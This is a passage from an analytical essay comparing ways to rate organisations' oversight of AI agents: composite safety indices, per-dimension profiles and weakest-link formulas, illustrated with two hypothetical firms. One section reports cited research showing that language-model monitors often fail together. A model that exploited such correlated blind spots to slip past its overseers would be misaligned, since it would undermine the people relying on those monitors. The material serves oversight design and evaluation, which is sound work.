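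The institute also acknowledges the limits of its evidence. Like the CASE scores of 35 deployments, its grades rest mainly on public information, so low grades may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, especially at companies that ignored the survey. The institute cannot independently verify what companies claim, and it assumes that official reports are truthful. Mistral, which ranked last, told the news agency whose story NDTV carried that the rating framework does not suit its approach. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, so its objection to some indicators may be fair, but this hardly explains why the company has published no safety framework.

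### How much of the grade concerns oversight

A company's overall grade in the index is not a rating of its oversight architecture, and the institute does not present it as one. The indicators that bear on oversight are spread over all six domains:

- Risk assessment includes independent review of safety evaluations.
- Current harms includes the company's response to serious incidents.
- Safety frameworks includes risk governance, which covers clear ownership of risks and independent oversight.
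- Existential safety includes the monitoring and control of models that the company uses internally.
- Governance and accountability includes the company's legal structure and three indicators on whistleblowing.
- Information sharing includes the reporting of serious incidents to governments.

Other indicators cover watermarks, user privacy, benchmark results and support for outside research. None of the 37 indicators is devoted to who can halt a system. A company could improve its overall grade by publishing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model) without giving anyone new power to stop the model.

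The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. These remarks resemble a rating for authority to intervene, and they are more useful to someone assessing oversight than the two companies' C grades. But a reader has to find them in the recommendations, because the overall scores of 2.28 and 2.01 combine this authority with everything else.

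This is a problem with the choice of indicators, and a supporter of composites can fix it by building an index only from dimensions of oversight. An index even further removed from oversight would not help. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another "safety index", which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so it rates the behaviour of models rather than the oversight around them.

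### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, has produced an overall score that is much easier to inspect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most advanced models.

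The researchers used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0 means the document does not mention the matter. They weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be for managing risk. The criteria form four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Where a company can reach the same goal in two ways, some criteria use the better of the two scores, so the overall score is not purely a weighted average.

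One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups, and a second did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, they published the score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disagrees can therefore point to the exact sentence it thinks they misread, whereas the directors in the earlier example had no such record.

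The scores are low. Anthropic leads with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, and Cohere comes last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
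| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The peer ceiling is a good example of what a composite score can show. It is the score a company would get by adopting every commitment that at least one company has already written down, and it is three times the current median. Because AI companies have already made these commitments, the ceiling is harder to dismiss as unrealistic for a young technology than a standard from the nuclear industry would be. The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, perhaps because banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades and AI companies could copy them. The ceiling does not show whether any one company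 could keep all these commitments at once, or whether a practice that suits G42 would suit Meta.

The governance criteria come closer to oversight than most of the Future of Life Institute's indicators. On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each score 90%. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders, and at Naver the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scores 25%, and the other nine companies score 10% or less. On internal audit, Microsoft scores highest with 50%, and seven companies, including OpenAI, score zero. On external audit, G42 scores highest with 90% for promising annual checks of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic follows with 75%, although its outside reviewers would check only whether it follows its procedures. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, so a sceptical reader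 may want to check G42's scores first.

Naver's 90% for board oversight adds little to its total score, which is only 10%. An average of 65 criteria should produce this result, since a strong board cannot do much with a framework that identifies few risks. But the total would mislead anyone who wanted to know about Naver's board. The criteria also concentrate on the top of the company, so they would reveal little about a clerk at A who has to ask IT to suspend a login.

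Organisations can be compared only on the same composite score. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each assessment includes. They assess only the wording of the frameworks, where Meta describes its threats in more detail and Google DeepMind uses more optional phrasing. The institute also considers research, testing and other conduct. A buyer who hears that a company "scored well on safety" therefore needs to ask which score is meant.

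The paper acknowledges that its percentages show only whether a framework contains a commitment. It takes the documents at face value and can't judge whether the process behind a commitment is any good. As an example of the risk, it cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document despite having promised to share evaluation results. The scores can also become outdated. Anthropic's 34% refers to a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer promises to pause unilaterally.

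### A survey and a commercial score

Composite scores can cover many more organisations if the organisations describe themselves. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024. It gave each organisation one score for its processes and another for its technical safeguards, each from 0 to 100, and divided each scale into five levels from "initial" to "optimized".

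For processes, the executives chose descriptions worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the researchers averaged the points. An average of 60 put an organisation in the third level. A safeguard earned 100 points if the executive reported that it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise. A half-finished safeguard therefore counted the same as none, which is stricter than giving 0.5 for a partial one.

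The score for safeguards covered only risks that the executive had called relevant. This makes sense for a company that doesn't need protection against, say, a kind of attack it never faces. But it also means that an executive who recognised one risk and reported dealing with it fully could earn 100, while a more worried colleague who listed eight risks might earn 40. The researchers got a broad comparison this way, but all their evidence consisted of anonymous statements.

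AIQA Global, a company in Chicago, sells a newer score called the AIQ Score, which launched in April and runs from 0 to 200 (Shashoua, 2026, *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability*). It uses 250 data points, 50 for each of five aspects of how an organisation uses AI. Oversight and accountability form one aspect, and the others are strategic alignment, technical robustness, compliance, and adaptability and education. AIQA's chairman compares the score to a credit rating. The company eventually wants to provide at least a "shadow" score, based on public disclosures, for every publicly traded company.

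AIQA's founders promise open methods and reproducible results, and say that an organisation with 10 employees should be comparable to one with 10,000 in the same industry. These are the company's claims about its own product. AIQA models its scale on IQ, with an average of 100. If the company adjusts scores to keep that average, as designers of IQ tests do, a score of 120 would show that a firm is ahead of its competitors, but not that its oversight is adequate. A whole industry could improve or decline while the average stayed at 100. A relative score might be enough for an insurer, which mainly needs to know which firms are riskier than others, but a regulator setting a minimum standard needs each score to represent a fixed level of oversight.

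### What organisations do when someone grades them

Supporters of public scores also hope that companies will improve to earn better ones. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The reasoning is plausible, and a journalist or job applicant can use a single grade more easily than a profile of separate ratings. But Stelling and colleagues claim only that assessment "may" lead to improvement.

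The AI Safety Index offers mixed evidence on whether grading leads companies to improve. Between the last two editions, Meta's grade rose from D to D+, and five companies have published and updated fuller safety frameworks. But the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, which alone could explain the new documents. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The index had been grading all four companies for some time, and Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the index began.

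Critics reply that organisations may improve only what the assessor grades. Stelling and colleagues accept that assessment could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company's conduct can also differ widely from its written policy. The institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but Meta has actively enforced an agreement that bars criticism of the company. The index also includes an indicator for answering the institute's own survey. This is defensible because the answers inform the experts, but answering the survey is among the easiest ways for a company to look better.

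A profile can encourage the same behaviour, but a total makes it easier because the organisation can choose which dimension to improve. Suppose a large customer requires an average of at least 0.8 and A has 0.75. A could pay its IT contractor for round-the-clock service, or give the clerk a freeze button and train her to use it. A could instead restrict the agent to office hours and have it announce every payment to her half an hour in advance. That would raise timeliness from partial to strong and bring the average to 0.83. A would keep its customer, but the clerk would still have no way to stop a fraudulent payment after being told about it.

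## The case for reporting each dimension separately

A customer who read A's six ratings instead of its average would have seen that authority to intervene was still weak after the average rose to 0.83. Supporters of a dimension profile want assessors to publish each rating with the findings behind it and leave out the total.

The case for separate ratings starts from the claim that the dimensions are different properties. Keeping a detailed log, for example, does not enable anyone to suspend a login. The properties do affect each other. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls his six dimensions of governance distinct but not independent, and argues that they start to fail together once people can no longer follow what they oversee. Something similar could happen on a small scale at B, where cancelling the night shift would lower the ratings for both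 authority and timeliness. But the argument requires only that an organisation can have one property without another, as A does.

Averaging the ratings requires an assumption about how much strength in one property offsets weakness in another, which nobody has established. Researchers could try to estimate this from the losses of several hundred companies with different profiles, but the weights described so far are based on judgement.

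There may be no fixed rate for trading one dimension against another. Better records would help B a lot, because a supervisor who spots a forged invoice there can freeze the agent before the batch of payments goes out. At a company where nobody can stop the agent, the same records would mostly help staff try to recover money that had already been paid out. The average rises by 0.08 in both cases.

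The repair also depends on which dimension is weak, which an overall score doesn't show. Six dimensions with three possible ratings allow 729 different profiles but only 13 different averages. Fifty profiles average 0.75, and authority to intervene is strong in 30 of them, partial in 15 and weak in five, including A's. A board that knows only its company's score of 0.75 can work out that the company is three half-steps short of full marks, but not which dimensions to spend money on.

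An assessor could give A and B these findings instead:

| | Rating | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Authority to intervene: weak | Nobody in the company can stop an agent, and the IT contractor may take until the next working day | Give the clerk, and someone on duty outside her hours, a switch that suspends the agents' logins |
| A | Timeliness: partial | The clerk sees a payment to a fraudster the next morning, when the money has probably gone | Hold payments to new or changed bank accounts until she has checked them |
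| B | Coverage: partial | Nobody oversees the agent that refunds customers | Add its refunds to the batches that the supervisor reviews |
| B | Visibility: partial | The supervisor sees only the amount and the payee, so she may miss a forged invoice | Show the invoice and the order next to each payment |
| B | Escalation: partial | The supervisor can phone one manager, who has no deputy and no deadline | Name a deputy and set a deadline |

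Each company has already done everything on the other's list. A consultant who sold both of them the same improvements because they had the same score would waste much of their money.

A supporter of composite scores can accept all this and print the separate ratings under the total, as the AI Safety Index does with its domain grades. The disagreement is then about whether the total does any harm. Supporters of separate ratings expect readers to remember and repeat the total, and the news story about the index did open with the overall grades and placings. They add that if the weights are guesses, the most quoted figure is also the least well supported.

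### Thirty-six ratings and no total

Rost published a full example of this approach in April 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six arrangements for governing AI or other dangerous technology, using six dimensions from political theory:

- Legitimacy: the arrangement justifies its decisions publicly, with reasons that the people subject to them could accept.
- Accountability: an independent body can find out what the governed party did, make it explain itself and impose consequences.
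- Corrigibility: outsiders have enough authority to correct, limit or halt the AI system.
- Non-domination: the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity: authority lies at the level where it works, with room for local self-government.
- Institutional resilience: the arrangement copes with stress and has no single point of failure.

An arrangement is strong if working mechanisms meet the requirements, and adequate if only minor gaps remain. It is strained if it has deficiencies it cannot fix without reform, and failing if it does not meet the core requirements and has no working mechanism for doing so.

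| | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
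| International nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

(The nuclear safeguards are in the sample because people often propose them as a model for AI.)

Rost gives his evidence for every rating. He rates accountability for medical devices as strong because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can recall a product. He also says a second analyst might choose adequate, because the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers to report their own problems once a device is on sale. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, fails on corrigibility because it depends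 on AI companies for access and cannot require changes to a model or block its release.

Sentencing software and the EU AI Act have identical profiles but need different repairs. Accountability is strained in the courts because the software's makers keep their methods secret and nobody has a duty to investigate errors. In Europe it is strained because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, and by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities they needed. A court could learn a good deal by making a software company disclose its formula, but disclosure would not help a country that has no regulator. The rating alone does not identify the repair, so a profile is much less useful for diagnosis if it is published without its findings.

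Rost finds that non-domination and legitimacy are the dimensions most consistently under strain. Non-domination falls below adequate in five of the six cases and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for accountability, corrigibility and resilience. He argues that this is because people must understand a decision to accept its justification or contest it, which becomes harder as AI systems grow more capable than their overseers. By contrast, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. The explanation is plausible, but legitimacy falls below adequate in only one more case than the other three dimensions.

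He also finds that the kind of secrecy changes as the systems become more capable. Forcing the makers of sentencing software to disclose their methods would solve much of the problem, but disclosure would achieve less with voluntary commitments. There, the AI companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results, and no outside body has the power to act on what they disclose.

Rost acknowledges that he designed the framework and did all the ratings himself, and that six cases can suggest a pattern but not establish its cause. He also notes that the arrangements for the most capable systems are among the newest, so their failures may come from immature institutions rather than from the capability of the AI. The FDA has been a regulator since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. He presents the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

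Separate ratings make it easier for those raters to say exactly where they disagree. Rost rates subsidiarity under the EU AI Act as adequate, although 14 of the 27 member states had designated no authority by the deadline. He considers this a lack of capacity and thinks the Act gives authority to the right level. A critic who believes that authority without staff exists in name only can change this one rating to strained and leave the other 35 alone. If Rost had published only a total for the Act, the critic could have called it too high but would have had to guess which judgement had raised it. A composite can offer the same advantage if its makers publish every component, as Stelling and colleagues did with their 780 scores. This argument therefore supports publishing the ratings, but not withholding the total.

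### A tree of measurements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to measure whether an AI application works as it should in the varied settings where people use it. In slides for prospective participants, NIST describes the index as a tree rather than a single value. The whole tree is the score, and readers can look only at the summary at the top or follow any branch down to the details.

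In the tree described in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the lowest level holds the raw data, such as one tester's answer to one question. Each point above summarises the points below it, using a rule that the designers choose and show to the reader. In the pilot version, the levels from bottom to top are single answers, questions, groups of questions, three types of test and one overall risk score. The three types of test are prepared prompts, attempts by testers to break the application's rules (red teaming) and ordinary use by volunteers (field testing). All scores run from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and the overall risk score is the highest of the three test scores.

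NIST (2025) gives these results for three applications:

| | Travel planner | TV summariser | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Prepared prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each top score comes from a different test. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared prompts but only 2.03 on the opinions of its field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the testers may have missed faults that the expert annotators noticed, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The high score also comes from a small sample. A developer who saw only the 6.30 might rebuild the application when the prompts needed rewriting instead.

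NIST warns against comparing the three columns, since each pairs a different application with a different task. Greenberg and colleagues also decline to rank the models because the pilot scores do not account for measurement uncertainty.

CoRIx measures AI systems, not the organisations that run them. NIST did not design the testing programme behind CoRIx for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. (The programme continues, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.) An assessor could still borrow the format to rate organisations. At A, the branch for authority to intervene could divide into the supplier agent and the travel agent, and then into office hours and nights, with the login settings and the IT contract at the bottom. If A then bought a freeze switch for the supplier agent alone, a reader could see that the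 problem remained for the travel agent.

### Grouping the same scores in two ways

How an assessor groups the scores affects which weaknesses stand out. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) built a maturity model that groups the same scores in two ways. They based it on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. The evaluator scores up to 60 statements about a company's practices, each from 1 to 5, and gives evidence for every score. One statement covers whether the company regularly evaluates and documents security problems in its AI system.

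One way to report the scores is to average them within each of the framework's four functions: mapping risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the whole process. A company that scores well on governing but badly on the rest may have written policies that it doesn't carry out. A company that scores well on governing and managing but badly on mapping and measuring may be acting on risks it doesn't understand.

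The other view averages the scores by dimension, such as fairness, privacy or security. It can show that a company has neglected fairness while advertising its work on privacy and security. The statement about security problems counts towards the score for measuring in one view and the score for security in the other.

B would also benefit from a second view that groups the evidence by agent. Its "partial" rating for coverage sounds like a moderate fault, but in the second view the supplier agent would look well supervised and the refund agent would have no supervision. Customers waiting for refunds would probably find this breakdown more useful than the "partial" rating.

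Strengths can still offset weaknesses within each of these scores. Dotan and colleagues rate a practice on how much of the framework it covers, how robust it is and how many kinds of people contribute to it. A practice that is medium on all three criteria scores 3 out of 5, and so does one that is high on two and low on the third. Averaging scores by function and dimension allows further offsetting. A profile therefore reduces this offsetting but does not eliminate it, and its designer has to decide how finely to divide the ratings. It is reasonable to stop dividing them once a low rating usually indicates the need for one particular repair.

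### Objections to the profile

The insurer considering A and B still has to turn each profile into one premium. Some profiles, however, can be ranked without weighting the dimensions. Greenberg and colleagues define a partial ordering in which one tree ranks at or above another only if the same is true at every point in the two trees. Applied to profiles, this rule ranks one organisation above another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It cannot rank A against B, because A is better on visibility and B is better on authority.

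The six arrangements in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* form 15 pairs. Under this rule, six pairs have a clear winner, one is a tie, and eight can't be ranked. One of those eight can't be ranked only because of a single doubtful rating. The UK AI Security Institute does better than the voluntary commitments on every dimension except corrigibility, where Rost rates the institute as failing and the commitments as only strained, because some companies have delayed or restricted their own releases. He acknowledges that a reviewer could rate the commitments as failing too. With that rating, the institute would be the clear winner.

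For the remaining pairs, somebody has to decide which dimensions matter most. Supporters of the profile would leave that decision to whoever bears the consequences. An insurer may care mainly about authority and timeliness, which affect how much money the agent can pay out before someone stops it, while B's customers may care more about the unsupervised refunds. A buyer could also set a floor, such as refusing any supplier with a weak rating for authority.

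This answer works well for someone choosing between two companies, but less well for someone choosing among 500. That buyer needs a written rule to apply to every company, and any such rule will aggregate the ratings. Even Rost counts the strained and failing ratings for five of his cases, from one for medical devices to six for the voluntary commitments. This count gives every dimension equal weight and treats strained and failing as equally bad. It therefore cannot apply the test in Rost's earlier paper, which considers each dimension a necessary condition and says that failing one is enough to make a proposal inadequate.

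Organisations can also advertise only their best ratings. Organisation A could truthfully tell customers that an independent assessor rated it strong on coverage, visibility, independence and escalation. An assessor can reduce this risk by publishing the whole profile and requiring companies to quote it in full, but then has to enforce that condition. A single score is harder to quote selectively, although A would probably advertise its 0.75 too.

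Six ratings fit on a slide, but few directors will study a tree with dozens of scores. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, describes a tree that lets evaluators zoom in on particular behaviours or out to a high-level score. That makes the tree easier to read, but it also puts a number at the top for people to quote. The summary could instead be text, which NIST's slides list as an option. For A, one sentence would be enough: "Nobody can stop the agents until the next working day, but records and reporting are good."

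Finally, choosing the dimensions is a kind of weighting. Suppose an assessor splits visibility into two ratings, one for the payment log and one for the documents shown with each payment, and rates A strong and B partial on both. A's average rises to 0.79 and B's falls to 0.71, although nothing has changed at either company. A profile is less sensitive to this, since readers can still see that A is weak on authority. But a reader who counts strong ratings will be slightly more impressed by A than before.

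Leaving out a dimension is more serious, because the reader of a profile cannot restore it. The six dimensions used for A and B, for example, leave out workload.

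## The case for a score limited by the weakest dimension

An insurer with several hundred clients needs a written rule for turning each profile into a premium. If that rule is a plain average, A's good records can offset the fact that nobody can stop its agents. Supporters of a limited score want a bad enough rating on one dimension to keep the overall score low. They accept that a strength sometimes makes up for a weakness, but think that whether it does depends on how the dimensions work together to prevent harm, which an assessor can often work out.

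### Oversight as a chain

Suppose the supplier agent starts paying a fraudster. To prevent the loss, somebody has to notice, the news has to reach a person who can act, and that person has to stop the agent in time. If somebody notices in 90% of cases, a noticed problem reaches the right person in 90% of cases, and that person then stops the agent in time in half of cases, the loss is prevented in 40.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5).

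| | Notice | Escalate | Stop | Chain works | Plain average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| Better noticing | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44.6% | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Better stopping | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Better noticing cuts the number of missed problems tenfold but adds only four percentage points to the chain's success rate, because the person at the end of the chain still fails half the time. Better stopping adds more, partly because stopping rose by 40 points and noticing by only nine. But each point of improvement in the weak step also has a larger effect. One extra percentage point on stopping adds 0.81 of a point to the chain's success rate and one on noticing adds 0.45, whereas either would add a third of a point to an average.

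The chain example doesn't fully support using the minimum either. An engineering textbook on Technocrazed retells Bazovsky's account of a design team that expected a system to be as reliable as its weakest component. This was too optimistic because the stronger components sometimes failed too. The team then tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was also wrong. In the table, the chain works 40.5% of the time, although its weakest step works 50% of the time. If all three steps worked 50% of the time, the minimum would still be 50%, but the chain would work only 12.5% of the time.

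A strength can even make a weakness worse. Telukunta and colleagues describe a "zero-touch deployment paradox". A company that automates the launch of new agents soon has many more of them, and the number of pairs that can affect each other grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Supervisors have more to watch, but their capacity stays the same unless the company also pays for help such as automatic triage. On the platforms they ran, supervision replaced releases as the main limit on growth. This is again their own experience, but B could easily have the same problem. If it launched ten more agents next month, its supervisor would still have half an hour for each batch of payments, but the batches would be much larger.

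### Backups and shared mistakes

The arithmetic changes when either of two controls is enough to prevent the harm. Suppose two monitors check every payment and each misses 20% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4% of the bad payments (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same payments, together they miss 20% and the second monitor adds nothing. Each monitor catches 80% in both cases, so the average and the minimum are both 0.8, and neither reflects how much a good backup helps.

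Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes cases in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Averaging the ratings for each dimension suits the first case, while taking the lowest rating suits the second. Even the best-shot case understates the reliability of two independent monitors, because each catches some of what the other misses.

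Independence is a strong assumption when the monitors are language models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of one model observed the same teammate in a group task. All three were wrong together 3.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent for GPT-5.4-mini, and 4.7 to 18.6 times as often for Claude models. Three independent payment monitors that each missed 20% of bad payments would all miss the same one 0.8% of the time. Multiples like these would raise that to between 2.8% and 15%. They come from a different task, so they only give a sense of scale, but at 15% three monitors would provide little more protection than one.

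Mixing models helps somewhat. In the same experiment, four different Claude models misread a teammate together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the models in the mixed group were individually less accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Two excellent monitors may therefore provide less backup than their separate test results suggest. Using monitors from two companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

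A person is probably a better backup for an AI monitor than another model is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to evidence that people and models fail on different inputs, but it says the independence of a given reviewer from a given machine should be measured. It also warns that the way a company organises the review can easily destroy that independence, as when a hiring tool filters what its reviewer sees. Reviewers may also rely on each other. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that adding people to a task that any one of them could do alone can make the system less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

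### When a strength makes up for a weakness

Auditors of company accounts already have rules for judging whether one control makes up for weakness in another. The PCAOB tells them to consider whether controls depend on each other or duplicate each other. They may give credit for a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts.

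In an example from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, the tags that track a company's inventory fail, but a physical count catches the discrepancy before it distorts the accounts. The count makes up for the tags in keeping the accounts accurate, but it doesn't protect the goods from theft.

Similarly, A's log partly makes up for the clerk's inability to stop the agent if the error is a duplicate payment she can recover, but it hardly helps if the money has gone to a fraudster. A's strong escalation route doesn't help, because nobody on it can stop the agent in time.

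A strength therefore makes up for a weakness if it can prevent or undo the same harm by another route, soon enough, and is unlikely to fail at the same time. Applied to a fraudulent payment, this test gives the following results for the six dimensions:

| Dimension | Role | What could make up for a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Link | Very little, since good oversight of one agent does not protect against another |
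| Visibility | Link | A bank's fraud check that uses different information |
| Authority to intervene | Link | Software that holds the payment, or escalation to someone who can stop it at once |
| Timeliness | Link | A way to reverse the payment after the overseer learns of it |
| Independence | Link if the overseer works alone | Review by someone with no stake in the agent's output |
| Escalation | Usually a backup, but a link if the overseer cannot stop the agent | An overseer who can deal with the problem alone |

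Most of the six dimensions are links in a chain, which counts against a plain average. Most of the controls that could make up for a weak dimension are also specific ones that an assessor would have to look for, since a high rating on another dimension does not show that they exist. Escalation is the main exception. B's supervisor can freeze the supplier agent herself, so the lack of a deputy matters much less at B than at a company where the supervisor has to ask someone else to do it.

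An average is appropriate when harms add up. B's losses from its refund agent add to any losses from its supplier agent, and preventing one does not depend on preventing the other. An assessor who rated the two agents separately could reasonably average the two ratings, weighted by the money each agent handles.

These arguments are about how the parts of oversight fit together, and data could overturn them. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) gives credit for AI-related capacity only where both opportunity and governance are present. It cites Munda and Nardo, who argue that a plain average assumes any dimension can fully substitute for any other. It also accepts that its rule would need replacing if data persistently showed that the two conditions did not depend on each other. The case for limiting A's score should likewise become much weaker if companies with weak authority and excellent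 records turn out to lose no more money than companies like B.

### Four formulas

Several formulas can limit the overall score when one dimension is weak. Here x₁ to xₙ are the ratings on n dimensions, with weak as 0, partial as 0.5 and strong as 1, as before. The floor rule in this example requires a rating of at least partial on the "authority to intervene" dimension.

| Rule | Formula | Organisation A | Organisation B |
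|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Floor rule | The average if authority ≥ 0.5, otherwise fail | Fail | Pass (0.75) |
| CASE index | 0.6 × minimum + 0.4 × average | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All four put B ahead, although the two companies tie at 0.75 on the plain average.

The geometric mean is closest to the arithmetic of the chain. It multiplies the ratings and takes a root to return the result to the original scale, so it ranks organisations in the same order as the product. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, uses it to combine six properties of a company's decision systems, including governance and human oversight, and then reduces the result in proportion to the company's unresolved risks. In his example, six scores between 0.70 and 0.95 and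 an unresolved risk of 0.10 give 0.74. A zero on any of the six gives zero overall. Sarker intends this, writing that extensive documentation cannot make up for a lack of meaningful human authority, a description that fits A.

However, his proof concerns only the formula, and he presents the framework as conceptual, with no validation in the field. The zero is also questionable. A's authority is weak, but its IT contractor does eventually stop an agent, so the chance of stopping one is low but not zero. If an assessor scored weak as 0.1 instead of 0, A's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.61 and B's would stay at 0.71. A would still come second, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the number assigned to weak, and nobody has much basis for choosing it.

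Floor rules don't require such precision about the bottom of the scale, but somebody has to name the dimension and set the level. An organisation just above the floor also receives its full average score.

All four rules also give A less reason to try to meet a customer's threshold by improving dimensions other than its weakest. When A announced each payment to its clerk half an hour in advance, its average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The CASE index would rise only from 0.30 to 0.33, and A would still score zero on the minimum and the geometric mean and fail the floor rule. If A instead gave the clerk a working freeze button, the CASE index would rise to 0.67, the minimum to 0.5 and the geometric mean to 0.89, and A would pass the floor rule.

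B has less incentive to improve under the minimum. It has three partial ratings, so repairing one or two of them leaves its minimum at 0.5. Telukunta and colleagues advise organisations to fund tied weakest layers as a package. That makes sense when the repairs only work together, but naming a deputy for the finance manager would help B even if nobody yet supervised the refund agent. That step alone would raise B's geometric mean to 0.79 and its CASE index to 0.63.

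### The CASE index and its 35 deployments

The CASE index is a compromise that gives the weakest layer a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4. The weakest layer therefore has more influence, but the index can still separate organisations that share the same weakest score. Telukunta and colleagues considered using the geometric mean, but every deployment they scored had a zero on at least one layer, so all of them would have scored zero overall. They kept the geometric mean only as a strict alternative.

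In their worked example, a company scores 0.75 for control of single agents, 0.25 for groups of agents, 0.50 for human supervision and 0.75 for the operation of its fleet. Its average is 0.56 and its index is 0.375. Raising the score for single agents to 1.00 or the score for groups to 0.50 would add the same 0.0625 to the average. The index would rise to 0.40 with the first change and to 0.55 with the second. Only the second would move the company up a level, because the next level starts at an index of 0.50.

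Telukunta and colleagues conclude from this that an organisation should fund its weakest layer first. The chain arithmetic gives this rule some support, but the example can't test it, because the result follows from the formula. The example also leaves out cost. An increase of 0.25 may cost much more on one layer than on another. They found that none of 22 software tools fully covered the oversight of groups of agents and only three covered part of it, so a company that had to build such tools itself might reasonably fund another layer first.

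Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 public deployments, and the results seem to strongly support a limited score. The index ranged from 0 to 0.125, so every deployment was in the lowest band, below 0.25. All 35 scored zero on groups of agents, while the averages were 0.25 for single agents, 0.23 for human supervision and 0.24 for fleet operation. They argue that a plain average, which comes to 0.18 across the sample, would make these companies look modestly immature when they are "uniformly fragile".

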